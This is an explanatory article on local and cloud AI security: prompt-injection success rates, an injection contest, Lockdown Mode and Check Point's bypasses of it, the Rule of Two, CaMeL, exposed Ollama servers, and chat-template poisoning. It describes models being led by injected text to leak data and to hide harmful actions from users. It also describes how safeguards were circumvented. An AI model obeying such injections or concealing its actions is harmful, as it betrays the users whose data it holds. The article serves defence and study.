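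The document test suggests the largest gap, but it is the least like EchoLeak. Half of its injections were at the end of the prompt, where a model has good reason to follow instructions. Those succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 57% for injections in the source files. All three open-weight models were also from older generations. Commercial models varied widely, with injections succeeding 56% of the time against GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and 11% against Claude Sonnet. Claude Sonnet was weakest when an injection told it to replace a correct value with a false one, which it did in 45% of trials. Watson and colleagues suggest that such an instruction resembles an ordinary correction from a user.

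At the command line, model size made little difference. The seven open-weight models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, followed the injections in 20.2% of runs on average, compared with 19.2% for the twelve commercial models. Qwen3-4B had one of the lower rates, at 10.4%, while GPT-5 followed them in 26.3% of runs. In the older Qwen2.5 family, the 32-billion-parameter model followed them more often than the 14-billion-parameter model.

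Some small models may look safer than they are because they often fail to complete the attacker's task. Another language model rated Llama-3.2-3B as having followed the injection in 29.9% of runs, but a check for concrete evidence, such as a stolen file, found such evidence in only 16.2%. For GPT-5, the two figures were almost the same. Llama-3.2-3B completed only 17.5% of its tasks even without an attack, so it was probably easy to mislead but often unable to finish the attacker's task. A local user who upgrades to a more capable model could lose this accidental protection.

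In the web-page test, which comes closest to ordinary lookup, the very small models did worst. The group labelled small had models with 0.8, 2.6 and 8 billion parameters. The next group, which included Qwen3.5-9B, a model that also fits on a laptop, had an average rate of 0.6%, the same as the commercial models. Small models also pointed out the injection in only 5% of runs, compared with 25% for commercial ones. In six runs, a model identified the injected instruction but followed it anyway.

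The format in which the software presented the page also affected how often models followed the injection. With plain text, the small models followed it 8% of the time and the other groups 2.4 to 3.4%. Most injections sit in parts of a page that people can't see, and plain text removes the signs that they were hidden. Full web code keeps those signs, but it was often too long for a small model to process. A version based on the page as a browser displays it kept many of the signs and avoided that length problem, so it is a better choice for a local assistant.

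Models of similar size can also differ widely in how easily they are misled. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), injections succeeded against Qwen-2.5 7B in 47.0% of tests and against Llama-3.1-8B in 27.1%. The rate for Qwen-2.5 14B, compressed to 4 bits, was 42.5%. Together, these results give a reason to avoid very small or old models for reading web pages, but they do not show that a newer laptop-sized model is always easier to mislead than a commercial one.

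### Determined attackers and repeated attempts

The planted instructions in these tests were mostly fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can revise an attack until it works. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. An attack usually counted as successful only if the model took a harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

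The contestants could see the conversation before writing their attacks and knew which action they had to cause, so real attackers would usually have a harder time. The four open-weight models, all far too large for a laptop, were less resistant as a group than the Claude and GPT models. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. That comparison is biased against the weaker models, because most of the attacks in the set had first succeeded against them.

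An attacker who knows which open-weight model a person uses can also download its published parameters and test thousands of attacks on it without a provider noticing and blocking their account. They would still have to guess how the person's software presents a web page to the model.

An attack that rarely succeeds can become likely to succeed when repeated. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about 63% for *p* = 0.5% and *n* = 200. Real attempts are not independent, as results for Claude Opus 4.6 show. VentureBeat reports that, in tests of an agent that operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. The formula would make at least one success in 200 attempts practically certain, but the actual figure was 78.6%, presumably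 because every attack failed on some tasks. With safeguards, it was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, so the same model's safety could depend heavily on the setting.

Nguyen and colleagues similarly found that the software around a model affects whether attacks succeed. They repeated 456 attacks that had worked in their simple test program, using the same models in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 22% succeeded again.

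They also tested defences on five models, using tasks on which injections had worked especially often. Explicit instructions not to follow commands found in files or other outside content cut the injections' average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. For Qwen3-4B it fell to 1.4%. Anyone can add such instructions to a local assistant at no cost, but they also lowered Gemma-3-12B's completion rate on legitimate tasks by 16.9 percentage points. Two separate models meant to detect unsafe text only reduced the average injection success rate to about 44%.

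## ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode: giving up live browsing to prevent data theft

The best defence Nguyen and colleagues tested still let injected instructions succeed in about one run in seven. A developer can instead accept that some injections will fool the model, and close the routes data could leave by. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the company announced it on 13 February for organisations such as businesses, universities and healthcare providers. On 4 June it began extending the setting to personal accounts, including free ones.

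| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Deep research, which compiles reports from many sites | Off |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT operates websites for the user | Off |
| Images | None from the web, and ordinary replies may not show any |
| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse, but users can upload them |
| Code made in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | Users cannot give it network access |
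| Connected apps | Restricted on personal accounts; administrators decide in larger organisations |

### How a page request carries data out

In EchoLeak, private data was sent out inside a web address. An ordinary page request can leak data the same way because websites commonly log the full address of each page requested, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. In the lithium example, the address might end with "bipolar", and the attacker could read that in the log even if the page was blank. Loading an image also sends a request, often without the user noticing, which is why Lockdown Mode restricts images as well as browsing.

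Without Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT uses a more permissive check. OpenAI keeps an index of public web addresses, collected by software that has no access to users' conversations. If a page's exact address is in the index, ChatGPT can load the page automatically, because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. Otherwise, ChatGPT looks for another site or warns the user. OpenAI decided against trusting sites just because they are well known, partly because many can redirect visitors elsewhere. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* calls the safeguard Safe Url and says it also covers searches in deep research.

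This check still lets requests reach outside sites and, as Liang and colleagues showed, an agent's choice of pages can reveal information even when every address is public. With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT reads OpenAI's stored copy of a page, and OpenAI says no live request leaves its network. The site's operator therefore doesn't learn the address or that anyone wanted the page.

### Why a fixed block is firmer than detection

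OpenAI also tries to make its models harder to fool. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an automated system that looks for attacks on the agent in the Atlas browser, so that the company can fix weaknesses before criminals find them. This makes attacks less likely to work, but defences based on a model's learned behaviour generally give no hard guarantee, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out.

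The chance of a leak is roughly the chance that the model follows an injected instruction, multiplied by the chance that it can then send data out. Training lowers the first probability, though nobody has brought it to zero, and a network block lowers the second. The block is ordinary software, so the attacker's wording doesn't affect it. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, praises Lockdown Mode because its blocking does not depend on an AI system that an attacker could mislead.

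The second number is zero only if the block covers every way data can leave. *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, November 2026) reported that the security company Check Point had found a way that OpenAI missed. ChatGPT can display web code as a working page inside the chat. OpenAI isolated these previews from the rest of the application, but a preview could still open a pop-up window that escaped the restrictions. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, before Check Point published its findings.

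Brinsa (2026), in *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open*, reports that Check Point researchers secretly collected chat messages from one version of the desktop application without the victim clicking anything. In a web browser, the victim first had to click inside the preview. Check Point said the flaw could also have exposed entire chat histories and uploaded files, but did not demonstrate this. There are no reports of attacks on real customers, and it is not publicly known how long the flaw was exploitable.

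Brinsa's broader criticism is that OpenAI blocked only the ways for data to leave that it had thought of. OpenAI had done the same with the isolated environment in which ChatGPT runs code. It had cut off direct internet access there, but the environment could still send data out through DNS, the system for looking up site addresses. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) warned that a single malicious prompt could use this route to leak messages and uploaded files. OpenAI had fully fixed the flaw before the report came out.

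These flaws are a reason to doubt that Lockdown Mode covers every route by which data can leave, but they don't make detection a better alternative. OpenAI could close the pop-up route to every attack by removing a permission, whereas a model trained to resist one attack may fail against a reworded version. Running a local assistant on a disconnected computer also protects against features that its developer forgot to restrict, because they have no connection to use.

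### What Lockdown Mode leaves exposed

OpenAI acknowledges in its help page *Lockdown Mode* that injected text can still reach the model through a stored web page or an uploaded file and make an answer wrong. For example, injected text in a stored page about lithium could lead ChatGPT to give false advice about a dose.

Connected apps can also leak data. In organisations that manage their own ChatGPT workspaces, Lockdown Mode does not automatically turn off every app. OpenAI advises administrators to avoid untrusted apps, and not to let even a trusted app make changes that an attacker might be able to see. For example, an injected instruction could lead ChatGPT to copy a private detail into a document that the attacker can open. Limiting a trusted app to reading data is safer, though it still gives the model more private information that could leak by another route.

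The rules for personal accounts are stricter. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reported in June that ChatGPT could use app data already copied to OpenAI but could not fetch live data or make changes through an app. As with stored web pages, reading the copied data sends no request to an outside service. The restrictions also disable ChatGPT's personal finance feature and its shopping agents.

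Lockdown Mode does not protect a conversation from OpenAI, which still receives all of it. The setting also does not change ChatGPT's memory or whether OpenAI may use the conversation for training. Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* noted after the February launch that users were still waiting for the client-side encryption OpenAI had promised. A court order like the one in the New York Times case could therefore cover a conversation held in Lockdown Mode.

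Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, keeps whatever network access its user has given it. OpenAI instead warns users with an "Elevated Risk" label, which it introduced with Lockdown Mode and applies to certain features of ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex. A developer who turns on internet access in Codex sees the label and an explanation of the risks. The label doesn't block anything, but the developer can restrict access to a list of sites. OpenAI plans to remove the label from a feature once it considers the safeguards good enough for general use.

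### An answer from this morning and one from last year

Suppose a regulator recalled a batch of lithium tablets this morning, and a user asks ChatGPT whether their batch is affected. With live browsing, ChatGPT can open the regulator's current recall list. In Lockdown Mode, it may have only a copy from yesterday or last month. OpenAI warns that search results may be "limited, unavailable, or stale", but doesn't give a maximum age for the copies.

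The older list looks complete, so the model may take the missing batch number as evidence that the tablets are safe. Stating the date of the copy would show the user that the list is old, but they would still have to check the regulator's site.

Stored pages work much better for the question "Who is the pope?", whose answer changed in May 2025. By December 2026, almost any general page about the papacy saved in the past year and a half will name Leo XIV. A model with no lookup and a knowledge cutoff before May 2025 would name Francis. ChatGPT could still choose an old stored article, but it can make that mistake on the live web too.

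The formula used earlier for offline copies of Wikipedia shows how quickly the cost grows. If a page is a week old, the chance that a fact on it has since changed is about:

- 0.4% for a fact that changes once every five years on average
- 21% for one that changes once a month
- 99.9% for one that changes once a day

A user can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat and ask about the recall there. They should leave their diagnosis out of that chat and turn off ChatGPT's memory first, since stored memories can end up in search queries.

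### Who needs it?

OpenAI describes Lockdown Mode as "not necessary for most users" and says it designed the setting for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, gave a broader description in a post that Willison quotes, saying that people may be at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or the kind of data they handle.

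The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* calls the setting a "pragmatic concession" that removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful. It still says the loss is worthwhile for anyone who handles sensitive data in ChatGPT, a much larger group than executives and security teams.

Willison also concludes that if some users need Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT's normal settings must not provide robust protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI's explanation supports this, because the company says it disables some features entirely in Lockdown Mode when it cannot give firm guarantees about them. Those features are still available in normal mode.

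OpenAI's advice is reasonable for most people for now, since Khodayari and colleagues found few prompt injections on ordinary web pages and even fewer attempts to steal data. But someone who discusses a psychiatric diagnosis or a legal dispute with ChatGPT may fit Stuckey's description even if they aren't prominent. They lose little by turning the mode on if they rarely use agents and rarely need same-day information.

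### Meta's Rule of Two

Lockdown Mode is one company's setting for one product. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a general rule for developers, based partly on Willison's lethal trifecta. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
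- It can communicate with the outside or change something.

An agent that needs all three properties should work only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The third property is broader than Willison's "way to send data out" because it also covers actions such as deleting a file or making a payment.

Meta applies the rule to an assistant that manages a user's email. The developer could let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, or run it in a test environment with no private data. A third option is to let it read everything but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Lockdown Mode resembles the third design, since ChatGPT can still read untrusted pages and private files but has fewer ways to send data out.

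An agent can also switch from one permitted combination to another during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first uses the internet, then permanently disables outside communication before it opens internal systems. A local assistant could do the same instead of using the two separate sessions described earlier. It would collect web pages, cut its network connection, and only then open the hospital letters. The connection would have to stay off for the rest of the session.

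Meta supports the rule with examples rather than experiments and acknowledges that it does not prevent false answers. A design that follows the rule can also fail if the user approves a request without reading it.

### CaMeL: making the plan before reading the page

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, lets an agent combine private data, untrusted text and outside communication, but controls how information moves between them. Debenedetti and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and other institutions, published the design in 2025. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two language models.

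Suppose that a user asks an assistant to find new lithium warnings, compare them with the latest blood test and email the result to their doctor. CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, but no web pages or files. It writes a short program that lists the steps.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and operates the tools.
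3. When the program needs information from a page or file, a second model extracts it. This model has no tools, and the planning model never sees what it extracts.
4. The software labels each piece of information with its source and who may receive it.
5. Before each use of a tool, the software checks the labels against a set of rules. One rule might allow blood-test results to go only to an address in the user's own contacts.

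If a web page contains an instruction to send the blood test to a stranger, the planning model never reads it, so the instruction can't add a step to the program. The injected text can only change the value that the second model extracts (*CaMeLoT*, 2026), though the doctor might still receive a false warning as a result. If the page supplied a different email address, the label check could stop the message, provided the developer had written a suitable rule.

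CaMeL is less flexible than an ordinary agent because its planning model cannot read a page and then add a new step. If the lithium warning refers to a separate document with the affected doses, the program may not include a step to open it. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools such as email while attackers try to mislead them. Unprotected agents also fail some of the tasks, so CaMeL did not necessarily cause the other 33% to fail. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as "comparable" and reports that it stopped nearly all the attacks, while Peters-Gill and colleagues call the loss of task success comparatively modest.

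Tallam and Miller attribute many of the failures to rules that treat all untrusted information as equally dangerous. They propose allowing low-risk actions, such as listing calendar events, after a basic check and reserving the strictest controls for actions such as sending an email. They also note that using two models takes longer, and that data can leak without appearing in any message. For instance, a program could leak a secret number by requesting a page that many times, since anyone who counts the requests learns the number.

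CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each using CaMeL. The first read a database of job applicants, and the second, a coordinator, passed a summary to the third, which sent messages. The database contained an injected instruction, which the first two agents treated as untrusted data. But the coordinator included the text in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

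The researchers fixed this by having agents send each other instructions separately from untrusted data. In their wider test of multi-agent systems, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it alone and 0.0% with the new method. Agents completed fewer tasks with the new method, though the loss was generally smaller for more capable models.

CaMeL would not necessarily need twice the memory on a laptop, because one model could do both the planning and the reading, as GPT-5.2 did in the job-applicant experiment. But a small model may struggle to write a correct program before seeing any of the material, and would probably fail more tasks than the strongest commercial models.

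## Ollama servers left open to the internet

Lockdown Mode and CaMeL limit the damage when an assistant reads hostile text, but an attacker can also target the program that runs the model. Ollama, a free program for downloading and running models, is a well-documented case because it is widely used and researchers can count the copies that anyone on the internet can reach.

### How a private server becomes public

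Ollama runs a small server, a program that waits for requests, passes them to a model and returns the model's text. The requests come from a chat window or other software, such as a coding assistant. According to Ollama's documentation, the server by default accepts requests only at 127.0.0.1, an address every computer uses for itself, so other machines cannot reach it.

To use the model from a phone or a second computer, an owner can change one setting so that the server accepts requests from every network its computer is connected to. The server does not require a password, so anyone who can reach it can list, use or copy the models, or add new ones.

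A single configuration change is enough to put Ollama on the public internet, according to *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne. This is true of a rented server with a public address. A home router usually blocks incoming connections, so the same change at home normally opens Ollama only to other devices in the household.

Some owners open the server without changing the setting. Many people install Ollama through Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that the example command in Ollama's Docker instructions makes the server reachable from other machines. Docker also routes traffic around ufw, a common Linux firewall, so an owner may wrongly believe the firewall is blocking outsiders.

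*Bleeding Llama* (2026), an advisory from the security company Cyera, describes Ollama as open to all networks by default, which contradicts Ollama's documentation. The Docker version probably explains the discrepancy. *Probllama*, Wiz's account of an earlier flaw, reports that the standard Linux installation accepted requests only from its own machine, while the Docker version accepted them from anywhere.

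### How many servers are open?

SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans the internet, published the best-known count in January 2026. Over 293 days, they recorded 175,108 different Ollama servers in 130 countries. Many were online only briefly, with about 36% appearing in a single observation, while 13%, or roughly 23,000, accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. If the researchers identified servers by internet address, as such scans usually do, they counted a home computer again each time its address changed.

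Other counts from 2026 are much lower because they cover a shorter period or use a different search method. They include LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), the newsletter insecurestack's search in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, and a scan by the security company Rapid7 that Cornelißen describes.

| Source | Period | Open servers | Countries with the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days, published January 2026 | 175,108 in total | China, with a little over 30% |
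| LeakIX | February 2026 | About 12,000 | United States, China, France |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Over 25,000 | China, United States, Germany |
| Rapid7, described by Cornelißen | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 | Germany, China, United States |

China's share in the first row comes from The Hacker News (2026). Cyera's May figure of about 300,000 servers is far higher than any of the table's counts, and Cyera doesn't explain in its advisory how it got that number.

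The table can't show whether the problem is growing, because no two rows use the same method. The newsletter repeated a search that had found 1,139 servers in September 2025, but notes that the search engine had become better at recognising Ollama. Underhill (2026), in *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*, reports that exposures of AI tools in general rose by more than 60% over nine months. Some of the servers are decoys that researchers set up to watch attackers.

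### What strangers do with an open server

In the simplest kind of abuse, a stranger uses the model to write spam or phishing messages while the owner pays for the electricity or the rented hardware. A cloud provider can detect such use and close the account, but nobody watches an open Ollama server unless its owner does. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers have built an AI agent to take over exposed models and use them to steal login details and mine cryptocurrency.

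Attackers find new servers quickly. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that imitated Ollama and two similar programs. The first malicious request came within five hours, and over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. Most requests checked which models and versions were there, and requests to generate output came from only about 6% of the addresses.

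Rapid7 looked for traces of such visits in the model lists of the 7,675 servers it examined and found them on 4,209, or 55%. On 3,091 servers, someone had added entries with names that look like markers, some of which contained the server's own address. On 1,817, the list included models loaded from a bare numerical address instead of a normal model library. Loading a model this way shows whoever controls that address that the server accepts commands and can make outside connections. Some markers dated from June and were still there in November, so the owners had probably not checked their lists for months.

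On 55 servers, the entries contained coded references to files such as password lists. These references show which files the attackers wanted, but not whether they obtained them.

SentinelLABS considers tools the most serious danger. More than 48% of the servers in its scan advertised "tool calling", and it warns that outsiders could use such servers to run programs or read internal documents. The figure probably overstates how many servers allow this, because Ollama reports tool calling as a capability of the model. The model only writes a request to use a tool, as in a web lookup, and other software has to carry it out. A stranger who contacts Ollama directly receives the text of the request, but no tool runs on the owner's systems unless the software that runs the tools is also exposed or accepts the stranger's input.

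Rapid7 found embedding models on 28% of the servers and suspects that many belong to systems that search internal files. An outsider who can use the embedding model still needs access to the search index, or to the application that searches it, to read those files.

### Two flaws and their fixes

Ollama's server doesn't normally show one user's conversations to another, because the chat program keeps the history and sends it with each new question. A flaw in the server can still expose one user's conversations to another.

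Wiz reported the Probllama flaw (CVE-2024-37032) on 5 May 2024. Ollama did not properly check the information that came with a model from an unofficial source, so an attacker could overwrite files on the computer and eventually run programs there. The Docker version was most at risk because its server had full administrator rights. Ollama's developers wrote a fix in about four hours and released it in version 0.1.34 on 8 May. On 10 June, Wiz still found many vulnerable servers open to the internet.

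The most serious flaw of 2026 in Ollama itself was probably Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482), which Cyera made public in May and which is rated 9.1 out of 10 for severity. Ollama did not check the amount of data listed in a model file against the amount the file contained. If the listed amount was too large, the server read on into nearby memory, which could hold users' questions, the developer's instructions, passwords for other services and replies to other people. An outsider with access to the server could obtain this material without logging in. A question about lithium could leak this way even if the person asking had never used a cloud assistant or a search engine.

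Version 0.17.1 fixed the flaw. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reports that the flaw affected over 300,000 servers, but Cyera's similar figure counts all exposed servers, including any that had already been updated. Cyera also notes that coding tools connected to Ollama send it the files they read, so the server's memory may contain a company's source code as well as its employees' questions.

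SentinelLABS had warned in January that a single flaw could affect many exposed servers at once, because nearly half used the same compressed model format. Bleeding Llama was roughly this kind of flaw, though it was in the software that reads model files, not in the models.

### Tampered models

Besides its parameters, a model file usually includes a chat template, which defines how the software joins instructions and messages into one text. Anyone who can change the template can add instructions to every conversation, and the user won't see them in the chat window.

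The security company Oasis Security demonstrated this in August 2026 on NemoClaw, NVIDIA's free software for running AI agents in isolated environments. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) explains that NemoClaw had started Ollama with the setting that accepts requests from all networks, which also turned off one of Ollama's checks on requests from web browsers. If the user opened a malicious web page, it could send commands to Ollama through the browser and rewrite the template. The hidden instructions then applied to every later conversation, even when the agent supplied its own.

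Unlike the prompt injection in EchoLeak, this attack doesn't require the assistant to read the page, and the change remains after the conversation ends. It also works on servers that strangers can't reach from the internet, because the user's own browser delivers the commands. As of 25 August, nobody had reported a real attack, and the fix covered macOS and Linux but not Windows. Two days later, eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reported that NVIDIA had patched the flaw.

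Oasis Security changed a model that was already installed, but someone publishing a model could put the same kind of template in the file before anyone downloads it. Some older file formats are more dangerous because loading them can run program code. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face with malicious code that the site's scanner had not flagged.

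A familiar name doesn't guarantee that a model is genuine either. Rapid7 found 1,190 servers that listed models called gpt-4o, gpt-4 and claude-3-opus. OpenAI and Anthropic have never released these models for download, so the entries were presumably small models that someone had renamed. Users can reduce the risk by downloading from the original developer's page and by comparing the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the one the developer publishes. A matching checksum shows that nobody altered the file after publication, but not that the developer trained the model safely.

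### Updating a machine that stays offline

Nobody on the internet can send requests to a computer with no network connection, so a remote attacker can't exploit Probllama or Bleeding Llama on it. But the computer also stops receiving fixes. Its software may be a year old when the owner reconnects it to download a new model, and an attacker may then be able to exploit any flaw discovered in the meantime. A malicious model file copied from a memory stick could also exploit an old flaw while the computer is still offline.

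Even on a connected computer, Ollama installs updates on Windows and macOS only when the user restarts the program, though it downloads them automatically. On Linux, the user has to run the installation script again. Other local software needs updating too. A flaw rated 9.3 in llama.cpp, another popular program for running models, affected every version from build 11450 until build 12658 fixed it in 2026, according to ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026). The flaw was in an optional server that spreads a model's work across several computers, so most people who run llama.cpp on a single laptop would not have been exposed.

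In January 2026, the security company Striga told Ollama's developers that the Windows version did not verify an update's digital signature before installing it. An attacker who could interfere with the update request might therefore install a malicious program. The developers had not fixed this when Striga published its findings more than 90 days later, and the interim advice was to turn off automatic updates.

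That advice conflicts with the need to install other fixes. Version 0.17.1, which fixed the Bleeding Llama vulnerability, still had the flawed updater. A Windows user who turned off automatic updates would have had to download each new version by hand. For most people, an attack through the updater is less likely than one on old software that strangers can reach, because the attacker must control what the user's computer receives when it checks for updates. Someone whose server accepts requests only from its own machine has less need to update the same day.

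If a machine must stay offline, the owner can download the installer on another computer, check its signature and carry it over. Less strictly, the owner can keep the computer online but block all incoming connections and allow outgoing ones only to the sites that supply updates and models. Cornelißen recommends a similar limit on outgoing connections for servers because it also prevents a stranger from loading a model from an unknown address.

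### When a local program uses the cloud

Using Ollama no longer guarantees that the model runs on the user's computer. Ollama also offers web search and larger models that run on its own servers. The program looks much the same whether the model is local or in the cloud, but with a cloud model the whole conversation leaves the computer. Ollama promises not to store the content or train on it.

The names of cloud models include ":cloud". A user can also type `ollama ps` to list the models loaded into memory and see whether they are using the main processor or the graphics processor. To rule out both cloud models and web search, the user can set `OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1` and restart the program. Its log should then include the line "Ollama cloud disabled: true". Another simple test is to switch off the network.

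Cloud models also create a new risk for open servers. Rapid7 found at least one cloud model on 79% of the servers it examined. If a server's owner has signed in to Ollama, a stranger may be able to use cloud models through the owner's account and run up costs. Rapid7 did not send the models any requests, so it could not tell how many of the servers were signed in.

### Outages, withdrawn models and broken laptops

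A local assistant does not depend on a provider's servers. On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services were unavailable or badly degraded for about four hours and twenty minutes. OpenAI attributed the outage to new monitoring software that overloaded the systems managing its servers. A person with a model on their laptop could have kept working through the outage, as they could on a train without a signal. If their assistant normally uses web lookup, then without a connection it could answer only from its training and any stored documents.

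A downloaded model also stays available after its developer stops offering it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users after complaints. The developer of an open-weight model can delete it from a website but can't remove it from people's computers. This helps anyone who has tested a model carefully for one task and needs it to behave the same way next year, though its knowledge will be a year more out of date.

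In return, the owner takes over the provider's maintenance work. If a laptop fails once in five years and takes a week to repair, the owner loses 168 hours of use, or about 34 hours a year on average. A cloud service would need nearly eight outages like OpenAI's every year to match that downtime. A cloud user whose laptop breaks can also sign in from a phone, while a local user needs a second computer with enough memory to run the model.

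A backup shortens the interruption. The model is usually easy to download again, but the chat history, settings and index of the user's documents may exist nowhere else. If the user depends on a particular version of the model, the backup should include the model file, since the publisher may withdraw it. A copy of gpt-oss-20b fits on an ordinary memory stick. The backup of the chats and documents needs encryption, because a thief can read everything on an unencrypted drive.

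## Apple's Siri AI: on-device models, private servers and the web

An Ollama user can check a model's name to see whether it runs in the cloud. With Siri AI on recent iPhones, Apple's software decides for each request whether to use the cloud, and it can also search the web without being told to. Apple (2026) announced Siri AI in June. It reached the public on 14 September as part of iOS 27, the iPhone's new operating system, according to *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* (Miller, 2026).

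Siri AI can answer general questions, search the user's messages, emails and photos, read what is on the screen and carry out tasks in apps. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes the "system orchestrator", the software that connects these abilities. Apple says the index of the user's content works entirely on the device. However, a passage found through the index can still leave the phone, because a model on a server needs that text to answer a question about it.

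### Five models, two of them on the device

Apple developed its third generation of models with Google, using the technology behind Google's Gemini. Apple lists five:

| Model | Where it runs | Parameters | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | The device | 3 billion | General text and image tasks |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Newer devices only | 20 billion, with 1 to 4 billion in use | Voices and dictation, among others |
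| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple chips | Not given | General requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple chips | Not given | Creating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | NVIDIA chips in Google Cloud | Not given | Complex reasoning and using tools |

Stan (2026) reports in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* that the model in Google Cloud has 1.2 trillion parameters, 60 times as many as the largest on-device model.

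The 20-billion-parameter model would be too big for a phone if all of it had to be in working memory. At 4 bits per parameter it would take up 10 gigabytes, and Apple requires only 12 gigabytes of memory on the iPads and Macs that run it. Apple's solution is to keep the full model in flash storage, where the device also keeps apps and photos, and load only part of it:

1. A small part of the model reads the prompt and picks a set of experts, the blocks of parameters that suit this request.
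2. The software copies those experts into working memory and joins them to a large shared part that every request uses.
3. The result is a model of 1 to 4 billion parameters, or 0.5 to 2 gigabytes at 4 bits, which writes the answer.
4. During the answer, the software periodically picks the experts again.

The gpt-oss models choose experts for every word fragment, which would be too slow on a phone that has to load those experts from storage. If each fragment needed half a gigabyte of new parameters and the storage delivered 2 gigabytes a second, the phone would produce at most four fragments a second. Choosing experts once per prompt would instead require a single quarter-second wait at the start.

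The design uses a lot of storage. Christoffel (2026) reports the increase that came with iOS 27 in *Apple Intelligence now requires almost double the iPhone storage on latest models*. The design may also limit what the model can recall, since the model can't use a fact held in an expert that the software didn't load for that answer. Bojie Li's finding that a model's total size predicts its knowledge might therefore not fully apply.

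Apple's published tests don't show how much the models know. They compare the models with Apple's own older ones, and the results from the beta period include no separate score for truthfulness, although graders assessed it. Graders preferred AFM 3 Core on 45.6% of prompts and its predecessor on 23.3%. For AFM 3 Cloud, the figures were 64.7% and 8.7%. In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci finds the models "subpar compared to the competition" for anything beyond a simple factual question, but values the assistant's access to personal information and apps.

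### How Private Cloud Compute handles a request

When a request needs a larger model, the phone can send it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system of protected servers. A language model can only work with readable text, so Apple can't use end-to-end encryption, in which nobody but the people communicating can decrypt a message. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains the original design, from 2024, in which the server decrypts the request but its operator cannot read it:

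1. The phone asks for available servers and receives the details of a small group of them. Each server has a certificate for its hardware and supplies a signed measurement, a kind of fingerprint, of the software it is running.
2. The phone checks the measurement against a public log of software releases. If it finds no match, it sends nothing.
3. The phone encrypts the prompt so that only those servers can decrypt it. The equipment that directs traffic inside the data centre has no key.
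4. The request passes through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's IP address from Apple. A single-use credential shows that the request is valid without showing who made it.
5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the user's data.

An ordinary cloud company could also promise the last step, but Apple tries to enforce it by leaving out the tools that would let staff break the promise. The servers have no remote login or general-purpose logging, and they can't load new code while running. Each server also encrypts its storage with a random key that it discards when it restarts, which makes anything stored before then unreadable.

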